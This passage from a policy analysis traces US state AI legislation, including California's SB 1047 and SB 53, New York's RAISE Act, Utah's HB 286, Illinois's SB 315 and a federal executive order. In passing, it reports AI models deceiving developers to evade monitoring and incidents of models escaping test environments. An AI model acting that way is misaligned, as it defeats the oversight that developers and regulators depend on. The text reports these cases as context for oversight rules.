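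The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill set strict standards for a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings or for "critical decision-making".

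That last complaint fits poorly with the spillover claim. Colorado's law and AB 2930 regulated AI according to the decisions it affected, so Newsom was faulting a frontier bill for not doing what the discrimination bills did. A governor who had turned against Colorado's approach would have been unlikely to choose that argument. But veto messages are written to justify a veto, so he may not have meant it as a promise to sign a discrimination bill.

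Newsom also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence. He did not argue that state laws would create a patchwork of rules.

### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from AI experts, who favored public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation of models. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around the report, worked with the governor's office and appealed directly to the large AI companies, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

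| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat | The attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the act's own rules |
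| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Publication | A redacted safety plan | The framework, plus a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
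| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

For any model covered by SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's duty of care, which probably matters more than the lower penalty. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that a developer had done too little to prevent a catastrophe even if it had kept every promise in its safety plan, whereas a developer that keeps its promises under SB 53 faces little risk of action by the attorney general.

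In SB 53, legislators took most of the experts' advice but did not require outside evaluation. A developer only has to say whether it uses outside assessors. The White House still objected to SB 53 enough to name it in a leaked draft order.

Texas and Connecticut legislators had dropped a duty of reasonable care from their discrimination bills earlier in 2025, and Colorado's did so in 2026. The duty thus disappeared from both discrimination and frontier legislation within about fourteen months. But Newsom's recent veto of a bill containing the duty gave Wiener a much more direct reason to drop it than spillover from the discrimination bills.

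### AB 1018: narrowed twice, never put to a final vote

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the state Assembly, introduced her first algorithmic-discrimination bill, AB 331, in 2023, a year before Colorado enacted its law. The bill died in committee. A second version, AB 2930, followed in 2024, and she introduced a third, AB 1018, in February 2025.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) analyzes the bill as it stood that July, when it was stricter than Colorado's law in several ways. It covered any system that made or "facilitated" a consequential decision, so a retailer using hiring software would have had duties even if a manager read every application and treated the software's ranking as one input among many. The vendor would have had to document any reasonably likely disparate impact and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. The retailer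 would also have needed an audit if the software affected more than 6,000 people in three years, and fifty job openings with 150 applicants each would have passed that threshold. Penalties could have reached $25,000 per violation, compared with $1,000 for an ordinary violation of Virginia's vetoed bill.

The committee's main example of the problem was an Amazon recruiting tool. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and by 2015 had realized that it did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. A mandatory evaluation would plausibly have caught this, but Amazon caught it without one, so the example is better evidence about how such bias arises than about whether companies need a law to make them look for it.

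More than sixty organizations opposed the bill, including hospitals, dentists, insurers, credit unions and the University of California. Lenders, for example, objected that a right to appeal would require a kind of manual underwriting that the mortgage industry had not regularly used for nearly three decades.

In July, Bauer-Kahan scaled back the bill. She removed the right to opt out of automated decisions and the audits for companies that used the tools, delayed the vendors' audits until 2030, and exempted many financial companies from the developer duties. The Assembly had already passed the bill 50 to 16, and two Senate committees approved it by wide margins. Wiener, the author of both frontier bills, voted for it in one of those committees, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025).

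The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the industry coalition, still told senators in September that the bill "spells disaster for California's economy". In the same alert, CalChamber (2025) cited a legislative estimate of nearly $80 million in costs for four parts of the state government, with hundreds of millions more possible elsewhere. AB 1018 also covered public bodies that used such software, and much of the cost would have come from the state's own compliance. That is probably why the estimate was far above what Virginia's officials had expected their state to spend.

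On September 12, in the final hours of the 2025 session, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Her wish to talk to Newsom suggests that she was worried about a veto, though he had not publicly threatened one. Connecticut's speaker had twice held back a bill because of a similar worry.

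She narrowed the bill again in August 2026. The new version required no audits or detailed impact assessments, and several duties applied only when someone received an adverse outcome, such as a rejection. The Orange County Business Council called these changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill (*Automated decision systems legislation reactivated*, 2026).

These cuts resembled Colorado's that May, since both states kept notices and appeals and dropped the requirements to look for discrimination. But the Chamber had asked for nearly the opposite. In 2025 it wanted the notice and appeal rights deleted "in full" and described impact assessments for high-risk systems as a shared objective, provided that companies could do their own. By August 2026 legislators had removed the assessments, which the Chamber had said it could accept. It might also have objected to a bill that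 required only assessments, but nobody tested that.

The Senate last amended AB 1018 on August 28 and had it ready for a vote on August 30, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, which listed no vote as of September 1. The two-year session had ended on August 31, so the bill died at the same stage as AB 2930. None of the three bills has reached Newsom.

### Workplace algorithms and the privacy agency

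Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, got further with SB 7, which covered only employment. The bill would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' notice before using an automated decision system, and to let workers correct data and appeal decisions. CalChamber (2025) put the cost to businesses at more than $1 billion. The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it on October 13, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 7*.

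Newsom objected that the duty to warn workers whenever a system could affect their working conditions was too broad, as Maxwell reports in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). McNerney responded by leaving the advance notice out of his 2026 bill, SB 947, which also omitted protections for gig workers that Uber and Lyft had fought. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

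SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone. If they rely on it primarily, a human must check the result against other information, such as personnel records, and the worker must get a written notice afterwards. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

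The ban covers firing and discipline, so it would do little for an applicant whom a hiring tool ranked 150th. It also deals with one worker at a time, so a manager could corroborate each of thirty dismissals without noticing that the software had flagged mostly women. CalChamber still opposed the bill for "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

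Union pressure may explain Newsom's change of mind better than SB 947's narrower wording does. Johnson reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) that labor leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run. He signed seven of the nine bills. The narrower wording made SB 947 easier to sign, but he had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before, when his candidacy was further off.

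One of the health-care measures Newsom signed that day comes closer to the original aim of the discrimination bills. It requires developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). This duty closely resembles the one Colorado had repealed four months earlier, but it applies to only one industry. Newsom was evidently willing to accept such a duty when it did not reach every employer and landlord in the state.

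California also has general rules on automated decisions that are independent of AB 1018. The state's privacy law requires regulations on people's access to information about these decisions and their right to opt out, and the state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025. The rules are closer to Virginia's vetoed bill than to AB 1018 because they use the high threshold that CCIA recommended as a model for Colorado. Businesses could lobby the agency for a narrower rule but could not ask the governor for a veto, because the agency acted under an existing statute.

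### The 2026 oversight laws

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813, by McNerney, sets up a process for the state to approve organizations that assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing companies' compliance with state law. Both laws are useful for overseeing frontier models, and each legislator had also sponsored a bill on automated decisions.

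*The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours*, from the Office of Senator McNerney, describes the review system as voluntary for developers. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

AB 1405 also addresses one of the better objections to AB 1018, the Chamber's 2025 complaint that auditors would see sensitive information while having "no standards of care or liability". The new law sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity, but legislators passed it as they were deleting the audits from AB 1018. A future discrimination bill could use the registry.

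Newsom then returned to ideas he had vetoed. After a series of incidents in which AI models escaped test environments, he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out on November 18. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes it, the state would:

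- set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving them to each developer;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- have the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

This proposal would let the state order developers to turn off their models, whereas SB 1047 would only have required developers to be able to do so. The recommendations are considerably stricter than SB 53, but Newsom has already acted on the bills of his last scheduled session, so his successor and the next legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

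### The arguments the two kinds of bill shared

Opponents said both kinds of bill would harm innovation, but they predicted different harms. Critics of SB 1047 feared that companies would develop less AI, while critics of AB 1018 mostly feared that ordinary businesses would adopt less of it. In a March 2025 letter, SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, argued that AB 1018 would "chill the ongoing use and adoption of AI" and make California's businesses less competitive (SHRM, 2025). Evidence for one prediction does little to support the other. If a hospital puts off buying a scheduling tool, for example, we learn very little about whether a frontier laboratory would leave the state.

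Critics also called both kinds of bill too broad. Newsom made this objection to SB 1047 and SB 7, and CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) made it to AB 1018, saying the bill covered low-risk uses. The objection is more useful than the one about innovation because a sponsor can address it by narrowing the bill. Wiener and McNerney each returned with a narrower bill that was signed. Bauer-Kahan also narrowed hers, but it was not signed, perhaps because even the last version covered several industries at once.

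Other arguments were specific to one kind of bill. Critics of frontier rules based on model size said the rules would create a "false sense of security." Opponents of AB 1018, especially lenders, who must already explain why they deny credit, argued that existing law covers the problem. Concerns about costs to small businesses and public agencies also applied mainly to the automated-decision bills, since few such organizations would ever train a frontier model.

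By 2026, if not earlier, the patchwork argument had spread from automated-decision bills to frontier AI legislation. OCBC used it against AB 1018. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) used a version of it against SB 813 and AB 1405, warning that a California-specific auditing regime could add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). BSA had marked up Colorado's law in 2024 and opposed AB 1018 in 2025, making it the clearest case in California of one organization opposing both discrimination bills and a law that reaches frontier models. Its objection didn't stop either law, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both.

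Colorado came up only in the debate over automated decisions. In July 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned Colorado's law and Virginia's veto as background, not as warnings. The Chamber used Colorado more forcefully in an August 2026 alert, citing it as a good example. It contrasted AB 1018 with Colorado's law, which only the attorney general can enforce and which allows 60 days to fix violations (CalChamber, 2026). Colorado had just replaced its earlier law with this weaker version, which gave lobbyists a new standard by which to call California's bill excessive.

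That is influence between states, and it could limit what future discrimination bills contain, but it is not spillover onto frontier bills. Newsom did not mention Colorado in his message on SB 1047, and Colorado does not appear in the recorded reasons for narrowing SB 53.

Opponents of frontier AI bills in California could cite Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. For anyone arguing against AI rules in the state, a veto by its own governor was surely more useful than Colorado's delay of its algorithmic-discrimination law. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes the veto message to criticize an executive order on AI that Newsom signed about eighteen months later.

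### Which came first

Industry had already argued that SB 1047 would harm innovation when Newsom vetoed the bill. His veto came six months before Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill and eleven months before Colorado's legislators delayed their law, so the innovation argument against frontier bills cannot have started with the events in Virginia or Colorado.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its opponents would have objected even if Colorado had never passed a law, because the bill would have exposed them to lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A defender of the spillover claim could still point out that Governor Polis published his reservations about Colorado's law that May and Governor Lamont made his first veto threat the same month, so Newsom could have known about both.

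The dates do not rule out that Colorado's troubles later made an existing argument more persuasive. If that happened in California, frontier bills should have done worse as those troubles grew. Instead, Newsom signed SB 53 the month after Colorado delayed its law. In 2026, after a court had blocked Colorado's law and legislators had replaced it, he signed the two audit laws and then proposed powers over frontier models that SB 1047 had not included. Discrimination bills did less well than frontier bills over the same two years, but Bauer-Kahan's had been failing since 2023.

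## New York, Utah and Illinois: frontier bills after the backlash

New York's legislature passed a frontier bill in June 2025, three months after the Virginia veto. Legislators in Utah and Illinois debated theirs in early 2026, when Colorado's discrimination law was close to repeal. If the fights over discrimination bills hurt frontier bills, the effect would probably be visible in these three states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill after weakening it, and Utah's bill died after the White House opposed it. Illinois enacted the first state law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

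### New York: the RAISE Act and the governor's rewrite

Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that passed would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols, report serious incidents within 72 hours and hold back unsafe models. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that a New York governor can in effect ask for amendments after a bill has passed. Governor Hochul asked for a nearly complete rewrite.

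New York Governor Kathy Hochul offered the bill's sponsors a text almost identical to California's SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The eventual deal used SB 53 as its base and dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models. The legislature's version had determined which companies were covered by the computing cost of their models, while the deal reserves the heaviest duties for companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would avoid those duties.

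The sponsors won some provisions back. For example, a developer that finds convincing signs that a model is deceiving it to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely, must report this to New York within three days, even if it isn't yet certain. California's SB 53 allows fifteen days. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce the law, paid for by the large developers. The department has broad power to write rules, which no California agency has under SB 53. But CSIS notes that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections common in other frontier laws.

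Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. They introduced the amendments on January 6, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

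Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was about drafting and did not depend on Colorado, and she dealt with it by copying another frontier law. Bores said the deal had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

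### Which arguments opponents borrowed

Eight organizations and one individual signed a joint letter against New York's RAISE Act in May 2025, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). At least five of the organizations also worked against algorithmic-discrimination laws. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and R Street had lobbied against Virginia's bill three months earlier, BSA had proposed edits to Colorado's law, and CCIA later objected to discrimination rules in Colorado. But these groups lobby on all sorts of technology bills, and would probably have noticed the RAISE Act even if Colorado had never passed its law.

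The signatories did not mention a discrimination law, and neither did Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's policy director, when he asked Hochul for a veto that June. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) instead compared the RAISE Act with European Union rules, as NetChoice had done with Virginia's bill.

A third opponent, the American Innovators Network, represents AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. It ran a petition, *Stop the RAISE Act*, and a page of rebuttals, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*. Only some of these opponents' arguments were common in the fights over algorithmic-discrimination laws.

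| Argument | As used against the RAISE Act | Opponent | Use against discrimination bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | "substantial obstacles to innovation" | R Street Institute and co-signers | Common since 2024 |
| Patchwork | "a harmful patchwork of state-level regulations" | Hedger | Common since 2024 |
| Small companies | Start-ups "could be forced to shut down" | American Innovators Network | Common in Colorado and Virginia |
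| Liability for other people's misuse | Like blaming a carmaker when a driver speeds | Hedger | Not a main argument |
| Speculative risk | "hypothetical harms" | American Innovators Network | Not a main argument |

The last two arguments belong to the frontier debate, and frontier bills would have faced them even if no state had ever regulated hiring tools. Biased hiring software is hard to call hypothetical, since Amazon built some and abandoned it, but a model that helps to kill fifty people is still a forecast. The liability argument also had some basis in the bill. The June version required developers to guard against "reasonably foreseeable" misuse of products that people can use for almost anything, and Hedger had a point that a developer can't list every such misuse.

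The other three could have come from the discrimination fights, but opponents of SB 1047 had used the innovation argument too. Hedger also drew on internet law, citing a case about website design to claim that the state can't compel companies to describe the harms their products might cause. His group has enough experience fighting technology laws that it doesn't need to borrow arguments from the Colorado fight.

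The joint letter's recommended alternative is harder to reconcile with its signatories' record. They asked New York for "targeted regulatory efforts focused on specific misuse of AI" instead of rules on models. Three of them had opposed Virginia's bill, which covered particular uses of AI. They may have had in mind a use-based law they could support, but a legislator who had followed both debates could fairly have asked them what it would contain.

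The best evidence of borrowing is a memo that the American Innovators Network sent to legislators in June 2025. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reports that the memo opposed the RAISE Act together with a bill on training data and Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act. City & State describes Gonzalez's bill as requiring "ethical and transparent AI" and new reports. Those requirements are much closer to the subject of Colorado's law than to catastrophic risk, although City & State does not call the bill a discrimination bill.

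The network warned that the bills could bring legal trouble for teachers and for people who support victims of domestic violence, simply for using AI. That worry makes no sense for the RAISE Act, which applied only to large developers, though it might be reasonable for a law on companies and institutions that use AI. In its petition, the network made the opposite mistake, writing as though all three bills used the RAISE Act's vague term "critical harm". Anyone who read only this material would have thought New York was considering a single AI bill that threatened schools and start-ups alike. This is how spillover would work in practice. The network planned to spend at least a six-figure sum on spreading the message.

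It is less clear whether the American Innovators Network changed the law. After the signing, its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized "the unique needs of Little Tech". The new revenue threshold protects start-ups, so the small-company argument may have had some effect. But Hochul took the threshold from SB 53, and might have done so regardless of what the network said.

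Industry groups disagreed about whether the law added to the patchwork of state rules. Tech:NYC (2025), an association of New York City technology companies, welcomed the version Hochul signed as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" because it matched California's law, while the American Innovators Network complained that it added to "a growing patchwork". If states copy one another closely, the patchwork argument is much weaker against any single law, and opponents are left with a preference for a federal law.

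### Leading the Future and the Bores race

Opponents then targeted Bores himself when he ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress. He was one of the first candidates opposed by Leading the Future, a super PAC that investors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

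The super PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" in a statement to TechCrunch (*a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). They called the RAISE Act an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. In Texas, the charge of ideology had been about disparate impact and "DEI", but Moffatt and Vlasto did not connect it to either and named no discrimination law.

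The first advertisement, in December 2025, attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The second said he had made money at the data company Palantir from technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores's campaign called the second advertisement's claims false and defamatory. The group had spent nearly $120,000 on airing the first and had already recorded $326,000 in spending on the second, according to City & State (2026). The group represents industry and its donors include a Palantir co-founder, yet it attacked a Democrat from the left over Palantir. This suggests it doubted that AI regulation would lose him many votes in Manhattan.

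Leading the Future spent about $8 million in total against Bores. Groups that favor AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Bores lost the June 23, 2026, Democratic primary to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher. Lasher led 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

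Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act (Newsday, 2026), and after winning he promised the same agenda on AI, so the result should not be read as a vote against the act. He was already the favorite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, but AI groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win.

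The campaign may have had more effect on other politicians than on voters. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input becomes a target. If he is right, the spending threatens future frontier bills, though Bores's supporters sent the opposite signal by spending more than twice as much.

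Kovacevich thinks the super PAC's founders were responding to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation, and that none of this would necessarily have happened without it. On his account, the largest campaign against a sponsor of a frontier bill grew out of the fight over frontier regulation. Rogelberg traces the companies' move into elections to SB 1047. Kovacevich is not neutral, because his group opposed the RAISE Act. But he had also used Colorado's troubles to attack Virginia's bill, so he had good reason to bring up Colorado here if he thought it mattered.

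Leading the Future eventually accepted the amended RAISE Act but kept attacking Bores. It says it supports AI regulation if Congress takes the lead, which leaves little room for state bills on either algorithmic discrimination or frontier AI.

### Utah: a one-sentence veto from Washington

In 2024, the free-market groups fighting Texas's algorithmic-discrimination bill recommended Utah's AI law as a lighter model. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, sponsored Utah's frontier bill, HB 286.

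The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required frontier developers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. The bill was roughly SB 53 with child safety added. PYMNTS puts the maximum penalty at $1 million and reports that a committee approved the bill unanimously.

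On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., also a Republican. Its one-sentence message, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), said the office was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The office gave no further reasons and proposed no amendments.

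The White House also raised concerns about national security, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station. Michael Toscano, who directs a conservative group's technology program, replied that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China. Toscano considered this a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states sided with Fiefia and asked President Trump on March 3 to ease the pressure on Utah, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The next day, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) stressed that HB 286 created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no right to sue, but the bill still failed.

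The White House probably killed the Utah bill, though the timing leaves some doubt. KUER reports that the bill had been stuck in the House since the beginning of February, but the White House memo is dated February 12. Federal officials may have been pressing legislators privately before writing the memo, or the bill may already have been in some trouble. Fiefia took the memo as a sign that the White House was willing to collaborate, even though the bill was described in it as "unfixable".

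Utah's legislators had not turned against AI regulation in general. Bills on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes moved forward that same month (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

Of the three bills, HB 286 is the one for which the backlash's effect is hardest to judge, because the White House, its most powerful opponent, explained so little. Its memo was one sentence long, too short to repeat any argument made in Colorado. But the administration's agenda opposed most state AI laws, and its December 2025 executive order had targeted Colorado's discrimination law. If Colorado's law helped to produce that agenda, the backlash hurt HB 286, even though nobody in Utah was proposing to regulate hiring software. However, a leaked draft of the order had also named SB 53, so the White House objected to frontier laws in their own right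 and might have opposed a Utah version of SB 53 without any fight over discrimination.

### Illinois: the audit duty comes back

An early version of the RAISE Act required yearly independent audits. CSIS attributes their removal to "fierce opposition", and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois legislators put the same requirement into SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and kept it.

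SB 315 otherwise follows SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act closely. The outside auditor must check every year whether a large developer complies with its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't judge the framework itself, so a company with a weak one could pass. Still, the audit provides an outside check, while under SB 53 the public mostly has to take the developer's word that it follows its framework. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

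The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, 2026, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* (2026), which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and its president was helping to pay for the campaign against Bores while Illinois voted, but the company's support for the bill shows that its position on frontier laws evidently differs from Leading the Future's. One possible reason is that a large laboratory with a published framework can afford an auditor and would prefer three similar state laws to three different ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*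 (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "essentially a national framework".

Trade groups still opposed the bill. Particle News summarizes their objections as liability, standards and the effect on open-source models, which developers release for anyone to use and modify. The AI Alliance, which speaks for open-source developers, had made similar objections in New York, where it also criticized the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers. The reported objections in Illinois all concern frontier rules, and none involves a discrimination law.

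The recorded changes to the text also have immediate causes. Legislators responded to Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency by clarifying who can be an auditor, what an audit must include and how to protect trade secrets, according to the Daily Herald. They also delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and confirmed that private citizens can't sue under the act. The last change involves an issue similar to the one in Connecticut's fight over private complaints, but frontier laws in California and New York had already left enforcement to the state.

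One clause of SB 315 does look like an answer to the patchwork argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the clause reserves the regulation of AI to the state, which stops cities and counties from making their own rules. Companies could still face different laws in different states, but not additional ones from Illinois cities such as Chicago.

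The timing of Illinois's SB 315 is evidence against the claim that the backlash spilled over to other AI regulation. The Illinois Senate passed the bill, which is stricter than New York's frontier law, eight days after Governor Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's discrimination law. If Colorado's retreat had discredited AI regulation in general, SB 315 should have struggled that month, but no member of the Illinois House voted against it. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, may have helped the bill. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April, and CSIS credits it with increasing concern about frontier safety even in the White House. Fiefia's Utah bill had stalled two months before the restricted release.

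## The executive branch: Colorado's law as the case against state regulation

The White House opposed Utah's frontier bill in February 2026 because it went against the administration's AI agenda. President Trump had set out much of that agenda in an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws in general, but its only example of a bad one was Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law. That is close to what the spillover claim predicts. However, a draft leaked about three weeks before the order also named SB 53, California's frontier law, so the White House plainly had its own objections to frontier laws by then.

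### From the leaked draft to the signed order

The news site Transformer published the full draft, which was dated November 19. The draft first criticized SB 53, calling it a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. It then said Colorado's law might force companies to "embed DEI" in their models and make those models give false answers so that no protected group fared worse.

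They blamed both laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stir up fear of AI to get rules that suit their own companies. That accusation comes from the debate over frontier AI, where critics direct it at laboratories that support safety rules. It fits Colorado's law poorly, because supporters of that law mostly worried about biased decisions on jobs and housing.

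The signed text, Executive Order 14365, appeared in the Federal Register (2025). In it, Trump complained that fifty different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that states increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. Colorado's law is his example of ideological bias. The draft's sentences on SB 53, DEI and regulatory capture are gone, but most of the instructions to federal agencies barely changed.

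| Part of the order | Draft | Signed order | Can it reach frontier laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws named | SB 53 and Colorado's law | Colorado's law | |
| Litigation task force | Challenges state AI laws | Challenges state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy | Yes |
| Commerce review | Lists conflicting state laws | Lists "onerous" conflicting laws, and may also list helpful ones | Yes, mainly through a clause on compelled disclosure |
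| Broadband money | States with listed laws lose some of it | The same | Yes, if the review lists a frontier law |
| Other federal grants | Agencies consider attaching conditions | The same | Yes |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Considers a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | The same | Yes, very directly |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explains when federal law overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | The same | Hardly |
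| Proposal to Congress | No exemptions | Exempts child safety and a few other subjects | Yes |

The Justice Department task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful, so its mandate would allow it to sue California over SB 53. The department created another AI task force in November 2026, but that one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

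Several other measures depend on the Commerce Department's review of state laws, which was due by March 11, 2026. It is unclear whether the department has published it. The review must at least identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", which is Trump's complaint about Colorado's law, and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Most of what SB 53 requires is disclosure and reporting. The same clause appeared in the draft, where SB 53 was the obvious target, so it still threatens the law even though the final version doesn't name it.

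If the Commerce Department lists SB 53, California could lose money from a federal broadband program, but only funds for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. Agencies could go further with their discretionary grants and ask a state to promise not to enforce its law while it receives the money. Such a promise would disable SB 53 almost completely, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

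Publishing the review would also start a ninety-day deadline for the FCC, which regulates communications, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard would have very little to do with hiring software and would matter most to labs that have to report to California, New York and Illinois. A federal standard as demanding as SB 53 would do little harm to safety, but a weak one would replace three stronger state laws.

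The exemptions in the signed order apply only to the legislative proposal it calls for. Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (with an exception for general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and Utah's frontier bill contained child-safety rules when the White House called it "unfixable". Frontier safety is not among the exemptions, though officials can add "other topics".

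An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling, an agency acting under powers from Congress, a new statute, or a state willing to give way for federal money. Trump's order did not deter Governor Hochul, who signed New York's frontier law eight days later.

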